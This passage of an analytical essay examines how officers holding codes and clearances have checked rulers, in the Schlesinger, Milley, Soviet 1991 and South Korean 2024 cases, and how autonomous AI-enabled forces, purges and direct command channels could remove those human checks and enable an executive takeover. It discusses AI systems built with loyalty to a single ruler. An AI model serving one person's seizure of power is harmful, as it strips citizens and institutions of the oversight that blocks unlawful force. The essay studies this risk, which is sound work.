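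The Pentagon's own historians still accept the story. The OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence* credits Schlesinger with making sure that Nixon gave the military no improper orders, and recounts how angry Ford was when Schlesinger told reporters about the scheme. Ford's anger is good evidence that Schlesinger made the claim at the time, but not that the claim was true. Taylor presents some remarks by Brown as confirmation, but Brown described only the normal process, which would keep an order from reaching troops without the Pentagon's knowledge, and not a special instruction. Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind to Brown, but it is much less certain that it ever reached the officers who would have handled a launch order.

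Schlesinger was a civilian who outranked every officer he is said to have instructed. He could properly insist on hearing about ordinary military orders, but he had no legal authority to cancel a nuclear order from the president. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow his instruction. In practice, his power depended on their willingness to telephone him first. Nixon never tested it, and History News Network finds no evidence that he or his staff planned to use the military to stay in office.

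### Milley and Trump, January 2021

The Schlesinger story came up again in 2021, though its details are doubtful. On 8 January, two days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called several senior officers together. According to a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, summarised in The Japan Times (2021), he knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger". He told the officers to consult him first if they received an order to attack, including a nuclear one. The book says he asked each of them to agree aloud and considered the answer "an oath".

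Milley's own account is milder. His memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021), describes a short meeting "to refresh on these procedures" after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned to ask whether the president could launch nuclear weapons. Milley told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. He also told Pelosi that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health, according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*. His call to his Chinese counterpart the same day caused a separate political controversy. He testified that the Chinese had asked for the call and that he had coordinated it with the acting secretary's office, PBS reported.

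Both accounts of the meeting could be largely true, because the written procedures already included the chairman. A plan that Trump had signed routed communications between the president and the combatant commanders through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". Milley also wrote that a nuclear order requires a conference to authenticate it and discuss its legality, and that the chairman is one of the main participants. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, found that Pentagon guidelines give the chairman a part in the discussion, although the law leaves the chairman outside the chain of command. The dispute is about whether Milley reminded the officers of an existing rule or made his own involvement a condition of their obedience.

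On either version, Milley had no legal authority to block an order. The president needs nobody's agreement and, under the wording of the plan, could have ordered communications to bypass the chairman. In practice Milley had more power, because as chairman he was responsible for the command centre's emergency procedures, and an officer who had promised to call him would have held up an order at least until he answered. Knight-Boyle doubts that he could have done much after that. But if the officers took the promise as binding, they had accepted him as a gatekeeper with a power that no law gave him.

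### The Soviet briefcases, August 1991

In the Soviet case, conspirators cut a leader off from his nuclear weapons. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August 1991, communications failed at Foros, the Crimean residence where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. Senior officials were placing him under house arrest, and the next morning they announced a committee to rule in his place.

During the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, three officers were minding the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal through which the president could authorize a strike, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) includes translated testimony that prosecutors later gathered from the officers involved. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the head of the watch that the communication lines were meant to be off and would stay off for 24 hours.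 On 19 August the General Staff ordered the officers back to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory somebody had erased.

The two other people with such terminals were Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Tsypkin counts both as supporters of the coup, although the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction after describing Moiseyev that way. For a time, at least one of the plotters had a working briefcase while the lawful president did not.

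Several people later took credit for making it useless. Tsypkin relays reports that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed among themselves to keep the plotters' commands from reaching the nuclear forces, and that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the three commanders had decided to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that the main obstacle was the opposition of individual officers. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that Moiseyev gave an Italian newspaper a conflicting account, claiming that he had changed the codes himself and shut the politicians out. None of these accounts describes the plotters trying to launch anything.

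Accounts differ on whether the Soviet generals could have launched nuclear weapons without the president. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff section responsible for the president's terminal, testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet arms industry, said that the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike. The Moscow Times distinguishes two kinds of codes, which may reconcile these accounts. The briefcases sent authorizing codes, which conveyed political permission, while the military controlled the enabling codes that allowed crews to fire. An unnamed Western analyst told the paper that the generals could physically enable most systems without any authorization. Boldyrev may have meant the normal procedure, and Maslyukov what the General Staff could do if it ignored that procedure. If so, the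 generals had the power to activate the weapons, even though the legal right to order a launch belonged to the president.

The three commanders had no formal authority to decide who was president. Vice President Gennady Yanaev claimed the office, and Soviet rules provided for a successor to receive a briefcase. But his claim rested on a coup and the legislature had not accepted him, so the commanders had both good legal grounds and the practical means to ignore him. They may not have acted on principle alone. Tsypkin suggests that senior officers were reluctant to hand over the symbol of state power because Gorbachev might take revenge on them if the coup failed.

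The plotters had their easiest success with the president's telephone lines, a control point that no nuclear lock protected. The KGB, the state security service, ran the lines and cut them. Staff in Moscow learned about the failure that evening, but Boldyrev did not seriously try to find out what had happened until about 8 a.m. the next day. Tsypkin calls the weakness political, not technical, because officers long used to fearing the KGB accepted its interference. Gorbachev later failed to reassure US Senator Sam Nunn, who asked him about control of the weapons on 2 September, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Gorbachev's successors in Russia moved the president's communications to an agency that answers only to the president.

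### What carries over to AI forces

Governments built nuclear locks largely to restrain commanders and thieves. Feaver describes permissive action links as protection for weapons in remote places near likely battlefields, where someone might steal one or use it without permission. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise says that past reforms, and the president's sole authority itself, were meant to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes. No US nuclear lock requires a second official to consent to the president's decision. If armies copied the nuclear model for a drone fleet, launch codes would therefore strengthen the president against the generals but would not by themselves block an unlawful order from the president.

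People have stood in a president's way, though most of them had no authority to refuse an order. Schlesinger and Milley both relied on an officer in a command centre to make a phone call before passing an order on. If software checked the president's code and sent the order straight to the machines, nobody would be there to make that call. Feaver told the Senate that engineers have been able to remove people from the nuclear launch sequence entirely for decades, but that every generation of leaders has thought the idea foolhardy. Armies have been less reluctant to do this with drones, where a single error does far less harm.

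Locks would also become ineffective sooner on a force that fights every day. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which the more tightly superiors restrict a unit, the more reason it has to get around the restrictions, often without telling anyone. Nuclear crews rehearse launches but never carry one out. A drone commander who needed a code from the capital for each sortie would soon ask for standing approval or keep a copy of the code.

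The case for letting a president alone decide to launch nuclear weapons rests heavily on the few minutes available before enemy missiles land. A government that wants to send autonomous forces into one of its own cities will rarely have so little time, so it has a weaker reason to do without a second person's consent.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI-enabled forces is that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing power. A missile cannot guard a parliament, arrest a minister or clear a square. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup had at least one of the nuclear briefcases, but they still needed tanks and soldiers in Moscow. The coup collapsed partly because some of those soldiers would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament. An autonomous force able to patrol streets and seize buildings could have replaced those soldiers, and the officers who controlled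 its codes would not have depended on troops who might refuse. For decades, officers, including those on British submarines, have been physically able to fire nuclear weapons and have not used that ability to seize power. That is weak evidence that they could be trusted with an autonomous force, so the nuclear record probably understates the risk of a coup.

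## When officers' control would stop an unlawful order

An officer who holds a code or a clearance can stop a ruler's unlawful order only if five conditions hold. The officer must learn what the order is for, judge it unlawful and be willing to refuse. The ruler must have no way around the control point, and the officer must hold out until a court, a legislature or the public can act. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice the conditions affect one another. For instance, an officer who expects parliament to meet within hours has more reason to risk refusing.

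### Where a refusal breaks down

A ruler can hide the purpose of an order by making it look routine. In 2024 South Korea's military flew drones into North Korea. An appeals court found in December 2026 that President Yoon Suk Yeol had approved the flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. It sentenced him to 23 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Flying drones over a hostile neighbour can pass for ordinary military work, so a crew that knew only its route would have had little reason to object.

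A ruler who is refused will also look for another way to get the same result. The Pentagon had a new AI supplier within hours of its break with Anthropic, and a president can often dismiss an officer who refuses an order. On the night Yoon declared martial law, the legal director of the South Korean army's 1st Corps advised that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was illegal. The corps sent no troops, but other corps did, as Won (2025) recounts in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*.

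How long an officer must hold out depends on who can lawfully overrule the ruler, and how fast. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office 111 days after it received the case (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). A colonel can stall for an evening, but hardly anyone in uniform could keep that up for almost four months. This gives a ruler good reason to send soldiers to the legislature first, as both Fujimori and Yoon did.

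### The law on unlawful orders

American military law treats an order as lawful unless it is plainly illegal, and an officer who disobeys commits a crime if a military judge later finds that the order was lawful. Obeying is a crime when the order is manifestly unlawful, as in Calley's case. Many orders are doubtful but not manifestly unlawful, and an officer can usually obey these without legal risk but cannot safely refuse them.

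Soldiers get little help in telling lawful orders from unlawful ones. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, writing in Minnesota Lawyer (2025), point out that troops are not trained in legal nuance and are heavily conditioned to obey. Doubt about an order's legality can also make them afraid to obey it. Senator Elissa Slotkin said in 2025 that serving troops had told her they worried about their own liability for operations such as the US strikes in the Caribbean, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025).

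South Korean law required more obedience, obliging officials to follow a superior's command even if it might be improper or unlawful. In November 2025 the government announced plans to remove such requirements for civil servants and soldiers (Hwang, 2025, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*).

### Orders that look lawful

Someone trying to seize power will seldom order anything as plainly criminal as a massacre. A president might tell one unit to guard the parliament, another to move its exercise closer to the capital, and a technician to update the list of commanders whose orders a drone fleet accepts. Each order could be lawful on its own, and perhaps only a handful of people would know about the unlawful plan that connects them.

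Dan Maurer, a retired US Army lawyer who now teaches law, addresses a closely related problem in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025). He asks what a senior commander should do when the president orders the use of force at home, the order appears lawful on its face, and the commander believes it endangers the public's constitutional rights. Maurer considers generals who fear becoming accessories to a civilian's attack on the constitution, whereas civil–military scholars usually worry about an army that escapes civilian control. His recent example is the second half of 2020, when the Trump administration wanted to use troops for purposes ranging from riot control to election security, and senior officers firmly resisted.

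Maurer thinks neither professional norms nor military criminal law can settle such a conflict. Federal statutes describe the duties of senior officers in some detail but contain little about how officers and their civilian superiors should deal with each other. He proposes a "safe harbor" law that would protect a commander who defied an order in narrowly defined circumstances. It would restrain the president and also make clear where officers' discretion ends.

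The opposing view is that such defiance puts military judgment above the elected government. This view is old and has strong legal support. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the US Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and that subordinate officers have no right to review the decision. Maurer accepts that defiance endangers civilian control, and that civilian control is part of the constitution officers swear to defend.

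South Korea's military leaders announced after the crisis that they would not obey another order to impose martial law, and much of the public applauded. Junotane's *Is South Korea’s democracy stronger after Yoon?*, an essay on a foreign-policy blog, objects that the constitution allows martial law in a real emergency, so a blanket promise to refuse it breaches civilian supremacy. The objection is sound against a blanket promise, because an army that announces in advance which constitutional powers it will not help a president use has claimed a veto. The objection is much weaker against an officer who refuses a particular order because it would stop another branch of government from doing its job.

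A safe harbor could therefore make officers more willing to refuse, since they would risk less. It would do little to help an officer who cannot see what the order is for.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Yoon's opponents held a majority in the National Assembly and had blocked much of his programme. At about 10:27 p.m. he declared martial law on television. A South Korean president may do this in a war or a comparable emergency, but the Assembly can end it by a vote. The outcome therefore depended on whether enough lawmakers could reach the chamber. Yoon's side sent about 1,500 troops, and 12 Black Hawk helicopters carried special forces to the Assembly, according to defence ministry data in Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*.

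Senior commanders had little time to think. The army chief of staff, Park An-su, said he learned of martial law from the broadcast and was then appointed to command it. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law* also reports that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, warned commanders that he would treat any failure to obey as insubordination.

The helicopters needed permission to enter Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang, operations chief of the Capital Defense Command, refused it three times because the special forces would not say clearly what the flight was for. Under South Korea's official flight rules, KOCA's *ENR 1.2 Visual Flight Rules* (2016), authorities planning flights in the restricted area had to coordinate with the command beforehand. The command's air-defence centre still directs air defence over the capital, according to the 2025 edition. These are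 air-defence rules, and nothing in them suggests a check on the president.

The colonel refused because nobody had told him the purpose of the flight, so he did not have to decide whether martial law was constitutional. His case is unusual, because not knowing an order's purpose usually keeps an officer from refusing it.

The times below come from Won and from radio transcripts that Kang and Kim (2026) published in *On the day martial law was declared*.

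| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:46 p.m. | Colonel Kim refuses the first request for clearance |
| 10:59 p.m. | The Capital Defense Command orders the helicopters to hold outside Seoul |
| 11:11 p.m. | The helicopters receive clearance |
| 11:40 p.m. | They reach the National Assembly |
| 12:54 a.m. | A helicopter leaves the special forces' base with more troops |
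| 1:02 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| 1:14 a.m. | The additional troops land at the Assembly |

Won and several other writers say the refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. The transcripts show a hold of 12 minutes, and only 25 minutes passed between the first refusal and the clearance. The 40-minute figure therefore looks too high, unless it includes a late take-off. Even 12 minutes may have mattered, because the additional troops landed 12 minutes after the vote. Without the hold, and with the same turnaround, they would have arrived just as the lawmakers were voting.

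But the first troops reached the Assembly more than 80 minutes before the vote, so the delay alone cannot explain why they failed to prevent the vote. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, some lawmakers climbed the wall to get past the police, and many soldiers did as little as they could.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki of the special forces responded passively to a similar order. A commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his men to avoid contact with civilians, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). The soldiers' former commander recalled in Daum's *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon’s ‘warning martial law’ claim* that nobody fired at the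 crowd, though scuffles injured some soldiers.

That commander was Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces. He testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out before they reached a quorum. According to The Korea Times (2024), he halted the entry after his field commanders reported, "We cannot proceed". He did so at least in part because his subordinates had already stopped.

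Military lawyers objected to another part of the plan. Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, who led the Defense Counterintelligence Command, ordered his troops to seize the National Election Commission's servers. The command's legal director and all six of her colleagues told him that the search would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. The troops took no servers, which a lawmaker credited to passive resistance in the unit, The Korea Times (2024) reported. One officer heading to the commission turned back at a motorway rest stop. The lawyers could not block the order, but they gave other officers a reason to hesitate. In the United States, Brooks notes, President Donald Trump dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force within two months of returning to office.

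Most of the resistance that night came from colonels, lieutenant colonels and the people under them. *Who do the soldiers stand for?* (Wang, 2025) says the generals tried to carry out most of what Yoon asked, and suggests that age and patronage explain the difference. The generals were military academy graduates promoted by the defence minister, an older graduate, while the field commanders were not from the academy. This is a newspaper columnist's reading of a handful of officers, but Georgetown Security Studies Review also describes the top leadership as readily accepting the president's orders. The generals' compliance weakens the case for relying on senior officers to restrain a ruler.

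### What the courts found

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, it found that he had ordered troops to drag lawmakers out, and it attributed parliament's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. It also found that the cabinet had not properly deliberated and that ministers had not signed the declaration. An officer watching the broadcast could not have known about either defect.

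On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed. In July, in a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and falsifying the martial law proclamation, as Kim Tong-hyung (2026) reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

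The insurrection judgment matters for orders that look lawful. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the court refused to rule that an unlawful declaration of martial law is insurrection in itself, because such a rule could deter presidents from commanding the army in a real emergency. The decisive act was sending troops to stop parliament from functioning.

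This distinction lets officers ask whether an order would stop a legislature, a court or an election authority from doing its work. That is easier to answer than whether the emergency is real, which they usually cannot judge at short notice. Colonel Cho could answer that question about an order to remove lawmakers from their chamber. The test is much less useful early in a plot, when the order is only to fly to a landing site.

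The court considered what each defendant knew. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that it acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors had not proved that the two understood and shared the unconstitutional purpose. But learning of the plan late did not excuse senior commanders. In September the same court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Park, the army chief, received ten years. The judges found too little evidence that he had joined in the planning, but he had issued a decree banning political activity and asked the police to close off parliament.

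The generals could not take credit for their subordinates' restraint either. Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command had told his men to go unarmed, and the court counted this in his favour. It still held him responsible because the lack of violence was due in large part to reluctant field officers and soldiers and to citizens who resisted, according to Choi's (2026) iNews24 report on the verdict. The court found that Kwak had played the leading role in the move on parliament, although he was later candid.

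The government has since rewarded those who refused. It promoted Kim Moon-sang to brigadier general in January 2026, according to Financial News' *Government Carries Out General Officer Appointments Below Lieutenant General* (2026). The colonel who led the helicopter group lost his post, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Severely Disciplines Special Warfare Command Generals and Officers*. South Korean officers now have better grounds to expect punishment for obeying an order like Yoon's. They could not count on that on 3 December, because Yoon would have controlled the verdicts and promotions if he had succeeded.

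### What soldiers say they would do

In 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US service members and found that 80% understood their duty to uphold the US Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). The lab also asked an open-ended question about when they would disobey a superior. The poll ran from 13 to 30 June, according to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025). Marines and National Guard troops deployed to Los Angeles that month, which made unlawful orders a less hypothetical subject than usual.

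The result is an encouraging sign that troops know the law, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Respondents who recognise a duty to disobey a clearly illegal order may still not recognise an illegal order that looks routine. They also answer without the pressure of a superior giving the order.

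The poll is even weaker evidence of what gatekeepers would do. The United States has roughly 800 generals and admirals among some 1.3 million people on active duty, so a random sample of 818 would probably include none. If senior American officers were less likely to refuse than ordinary troops, as in South Korea in 2024, the troops' answers would overstate how often gatekeepers would refuse.

Opinions can also shift quickly. Another of the lab's surveys ran during a bombing campaign against Iran. Support among military-trained Americans for the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten percentage points as the campaign went on, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. Political pressure, however, could make officers less willing to refuse unlawful orders. In November 2025 a group of US lawmakers,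 all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, released a video about the duty to refuse such orders. The president accused them of sedition and the Pentagon announced an investigation of one senator, according to *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO.

### The same night with an automated force

If Yoon had sent autonomous machines to the Assembly, and none of them could move without Colonel Kim's clearance, Kim's refusal would have stopped the whole force. Nobody would have had to halt a column at a bridge or lock up the ammunition, and it would not have mattered that other units obeyed.

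But the officer would have less time. Kim first refused 19 minutes after Yoon's broadcast, and troops were still boarding helicopters two hours later. In those hours, lawyers wrote objections, commanders telephoned one another and soldiers could see that their supposed enemy was a crowd of citizens. If AI software planned the operation and the machines were stationed near their targets, the officer might have to decide before learning that the president had declared martial law.

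A more serious loss is the reluctant soldiers under the general. Kwak gave up when his field commanders told him they could not go on, and he would have received no such report if he had been commanding machines. In Seoul, most of the resistance came from the colonels and their troops, while the top commanders largely complied. Automation tends to remove the field officers and leave the generals. If the five commanders convicted in September had been the only people holding the control points that night, Yoon would probably have had the consent he needed. One night in one country cannot establish how generals usually behave, particularly since a loyal minister had promoted several of these generals. But a ruler planning an executive takeover would also try to choose the generals.

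A plot like Yoon's would still need people to remove lawmakers from the debating chamber, because no drone in service can carry out someone who is struggling. But armed drones might prevent a quorum by keeping members from climbing the wall. AI systems trained to refuse plainly illegal orders, which Torges discusses, might refuse to fire on the lawmakers. They would be less likely to refuse an order to patrol a wall, because it would not look plainly illegal. A drone crew would not have questioned a flight into North Korea for the same reason.

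## How rulers can take control back from their officers

Colonel Kim could delay the helicopters over Seoul because he still had his post and they needed his clearance. A ruler who plans further ahead can replace the gatekeepers with loyal people, build a rival force that does not need their consent, open a command channel that bypasses them, or field AI systems loyal only to the ruler.

Rulers usually take such coup-proofing measures because they fear losing power. But measures that stop officers from overthrowing a ruler often also prevent them from refusing orders, which can make an executive takeover easier. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

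| Method | What it needs | How visible it is | Cost in military competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the gatekeepers | Power over appointments and enough loyal candidates | High for top posts, though a retirement or a corruption charge can hide the motive | High if many experienced officers go at once |
| Build a rival force | Money, equipment and usually years | High, since it has barracks, commanders and a budget | Moderate, since two forces compete for people and equipment |
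| Open a direct command channel | Reliable links, and technicians who control the keys and software | Low | Small, until the ruler makes a mistake that a staff would have caught |
| Field AI with singular loyalty | Machines that can replace soldiers, and a developer willing to build in the loyalty | Low if the rules of obedience are secret | Possibly none, if the machines fight well |

### Replacing the gatekeepers

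The most familiar form of coup-proofing is "stacking". In *Trump's Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense*, Cohn (2025) describes it as purging officers who seem likely to question orders and choosing their successors for personal loyalty or political sympathy instead of merit. Lower-ranking officers could leave, speak up or go along, and they learn from a purge that speaking up brings punishment.

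Cohn expects the army to get worse at fighting other armies. People promoted for loyalty tend to be less able, and they are afraid to report bad news. Saddam Hussein was unprepared for the speed of the American advance in 2003 largely because none of his commanders would tell him what was happening. Each dismissal also means moving someone from another job to fill the post.

Automation makes stacking easier, because an automated force has far fewer gatekeepers to replace.

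### China's emptied high command

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating two of the country's most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, for serious violations of discipline and law. Zhang was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu ran its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls them the last two men at the top of the Chinese military with substantial operational experience. Of the six members President Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin is left. He made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

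The state removed both generals from the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the Communist Party expelled them from the party and the military on 21 September. The purge extends far beyond the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of more than 100 senior officers whom Xi has purged or may have purged since 2022. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent holders and that acting officers fill nearly half.

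Lim wrote in August that Xi could have refilled the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, and that because he had not done so, he seemed to find the vacancies acceptable. The Central Committee met in October. State media confirmed 33 more expulsions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026), and Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo. But according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), Zhang was still the commission's only general, which fits Lim's reading.

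Xi's motives are disputed. The official reason for expelling Zhang and Liu is graft involving "exceptionally large sums of money", as quoted in CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). An analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, stresses that official statements also accused the two men of challenging Xi's authority. A comparison of purged officers' biographies in the journal China Leadership Monitor found more support for the view that Xi is cleaning up the parts of the army most prone to corruption. Lim considers the reasons uncertain. The motive matters less here than the result, since even an honest anti-corruption drive removes the generals with enough standing to refuse Xi an order.

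Xi has meanwhile pressed the army to automate, telling it in July 2026 to "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Lim argues that the purges reflect Xi's distrust of human commanders, and that AI is supposed to make up for what the purges remove. Lim draws part of this argument from Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and concluded that the leadership may want AI decision tools to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

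Lim's own evidence comes from the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the commission's newspaper. It printed 45 articles in 2018, and 153 in 2025, that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. Over the same years, the number of its articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. So while Xi was removing commanders, the army kept publishing claims that AI cannot replace them.

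Lim started with more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of terms and nearby phrases such as "the commander decides". Nobody read and classified the articles individually, and Lim presents the counts only as a measure of how often the newspaper uses a phrase. Nothing appears in the newspaper without official approval, so the counts show the military's authorized position rather than what officers believe.

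Most of the rise from 45 to 153 comes from the paper writing more about the subject, since the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The consistency of the message is a more reliable finding. Lim found almost no articles, even from the earliest years of the AI boom, suggesting that AI could take over a commander's authority.

Lim also doubts that AI can repair the damage. Decision tools that rely on readiness reports, personnel files and logistics records will take in whatever frightened officers report, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness. Tools that use sensor data, such as those for tracking submarines, are much less exposed to this problem. The newspaper often discusses poor training data, with 77 articles in 2025 alone, and the commission's regulations warn against "fabricated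 training results". But Lim found no article that linked the purges to false reporting and, in turn, to bad AI. Perhaps nobody in the army has seen the connection, or perhaps nobody can publish it.

US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). A ruler can keep such a promise by involving someone he picked for loyalty.

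### Dismissals in the United States

On 21 February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about 16 months into a four-year term. Cohn writes that earlier presidents had sometimes declined to give a chairman a second term, but none had fired one. The administration removed the head of the navy, the air force's second-ranking officer and the services' top lawyers at the same time.

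Later dismissals included General Timothy Haugh, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, and General Jeffrey Kruse, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth fires top military planner*). General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, left a few weeks into the war with Iran, with more than a year of his term remaining, according to *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026). By June 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth had forced out more than two dozen senior officers with over 900 years of military experience between them, according to *Combat Experience as a Strategic Resource* (Schmitt, 2026). In October he removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Chiefs' head of strategy and planning.

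The government has given various reasons for the dismissals. Hegseth called Brown an honourable man but "not the right man for the moment". He did not want the top lawyers to act as "roadblocks" to the president's orders. An official attributed Sylvia's dismissal to leaks, according to CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner*, while a source quoted by Cook said the reason was a lack of confidence. In September 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals, and that those who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*. That figure includes abolished posts as well as firings, so it overstates how many people he has purged.

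Supporters see the dismissals as an overdue correction. The Week's *Why is Trump purging the Pentagon?*, a digest of press commentary, includes the argument that Brown and others were products of an "ossified" system that rewards conformity. It also quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that the military's lawyers had long favoured "risk elimination over mission success". The president also has the legal authority to dismiss senior officers. Cohn accepts that three- and four-star officers serve at the president's pleasure. A government that could not remove a general would have little control over its army.

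Cohn nevertheless classes the dismissals as stacking. She thinks they make a coup less likely and troops more likely to obey questionable orders at home, and that removing the lawyers suggests the administration plans to do things independent lawyers would advise against. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Hegseth’s Unmaking of the U.S. Military* reports that Hegseth has also blocked or delayed at least 80 promotions, more than half of them for women or Black officers, and that five former defense secretaries wrote to Congress expressing "deep alarm". Officers now have to worry that faithfully carrying out one president's policies will end their careers under the next. Paul Eaton, a retired major general quoted in IBTimes UK's *Retired Generals Warn Hegseth's Officer Purges Leave the US Military Exposed*, believes the aim is a force whose oath is "more to a person than to the constitution".

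A list of names cannot show what the administration intends. None of the stated reasons is that an officer refused an unlawful order, but a government would be unlikely to give that reason. The posts are more informative, because people in them would be among the first to see that something was wrong with an order. A military lawyer can narrow the targets of a mission, the chief planner helps turn a president's wishes into options, and the National Security Agency supplies encryption keys for the armed forces.

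The American purge is much smaller than the Chinese one and easier for outsiders to follow. The Senate has to confirm a new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the president had to waive legal requirements to appoint Brown's successor, General Dan Caine, who had not held any of the posts that normally qualify an officer for the job. Having to issue a waiver is a weak obstacle for a president, but it makes an unusual appointment public.

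### Going around the generals

A ruler can attract less attention by leaving the generals in their posts and sending orders around them. Xi has done some of this too. According to an account in the Deccan Herald, China's "chairman responsibility system", which he began to entrench in his first years in power, gave him intelligence and control deep in the ranks. Lim suggests that operational authority may now run through Xi and his personal staff, which would explain why he can tolerate a commission too small to function. *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) describes the commission as an extension of Xi's will, but also argues that the purges have isolated him.

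Rulers gain little from a direct line to the front when soldiers have to carry out their orders. Yoon's phone call to General Kwak made no difference because Kwak's soldiers had stopped. A ruler with a direct line to machines would not depend on soldiers. The ruler would need a working link, a valid key and a place on the list of commanders whose orders the machines accept, and a few technicians could set up all three during routine maintenance.

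Those technicians are gatekeepers until the work is done, but they are poorly placed to refuse it because they are junior and the task looks like any other update. Most would probably never learn its purpose. Once they finish, the machines can operate without the generals' approval, though the generals may keep signing approvals.

Bypassing officers reduces a force's competence only slightly while the ruler's orders are sound. When an order is flawed, no planner is there to notice that the coordinates are wrong or that the target moved yesterday.

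### AI systems that obey one person

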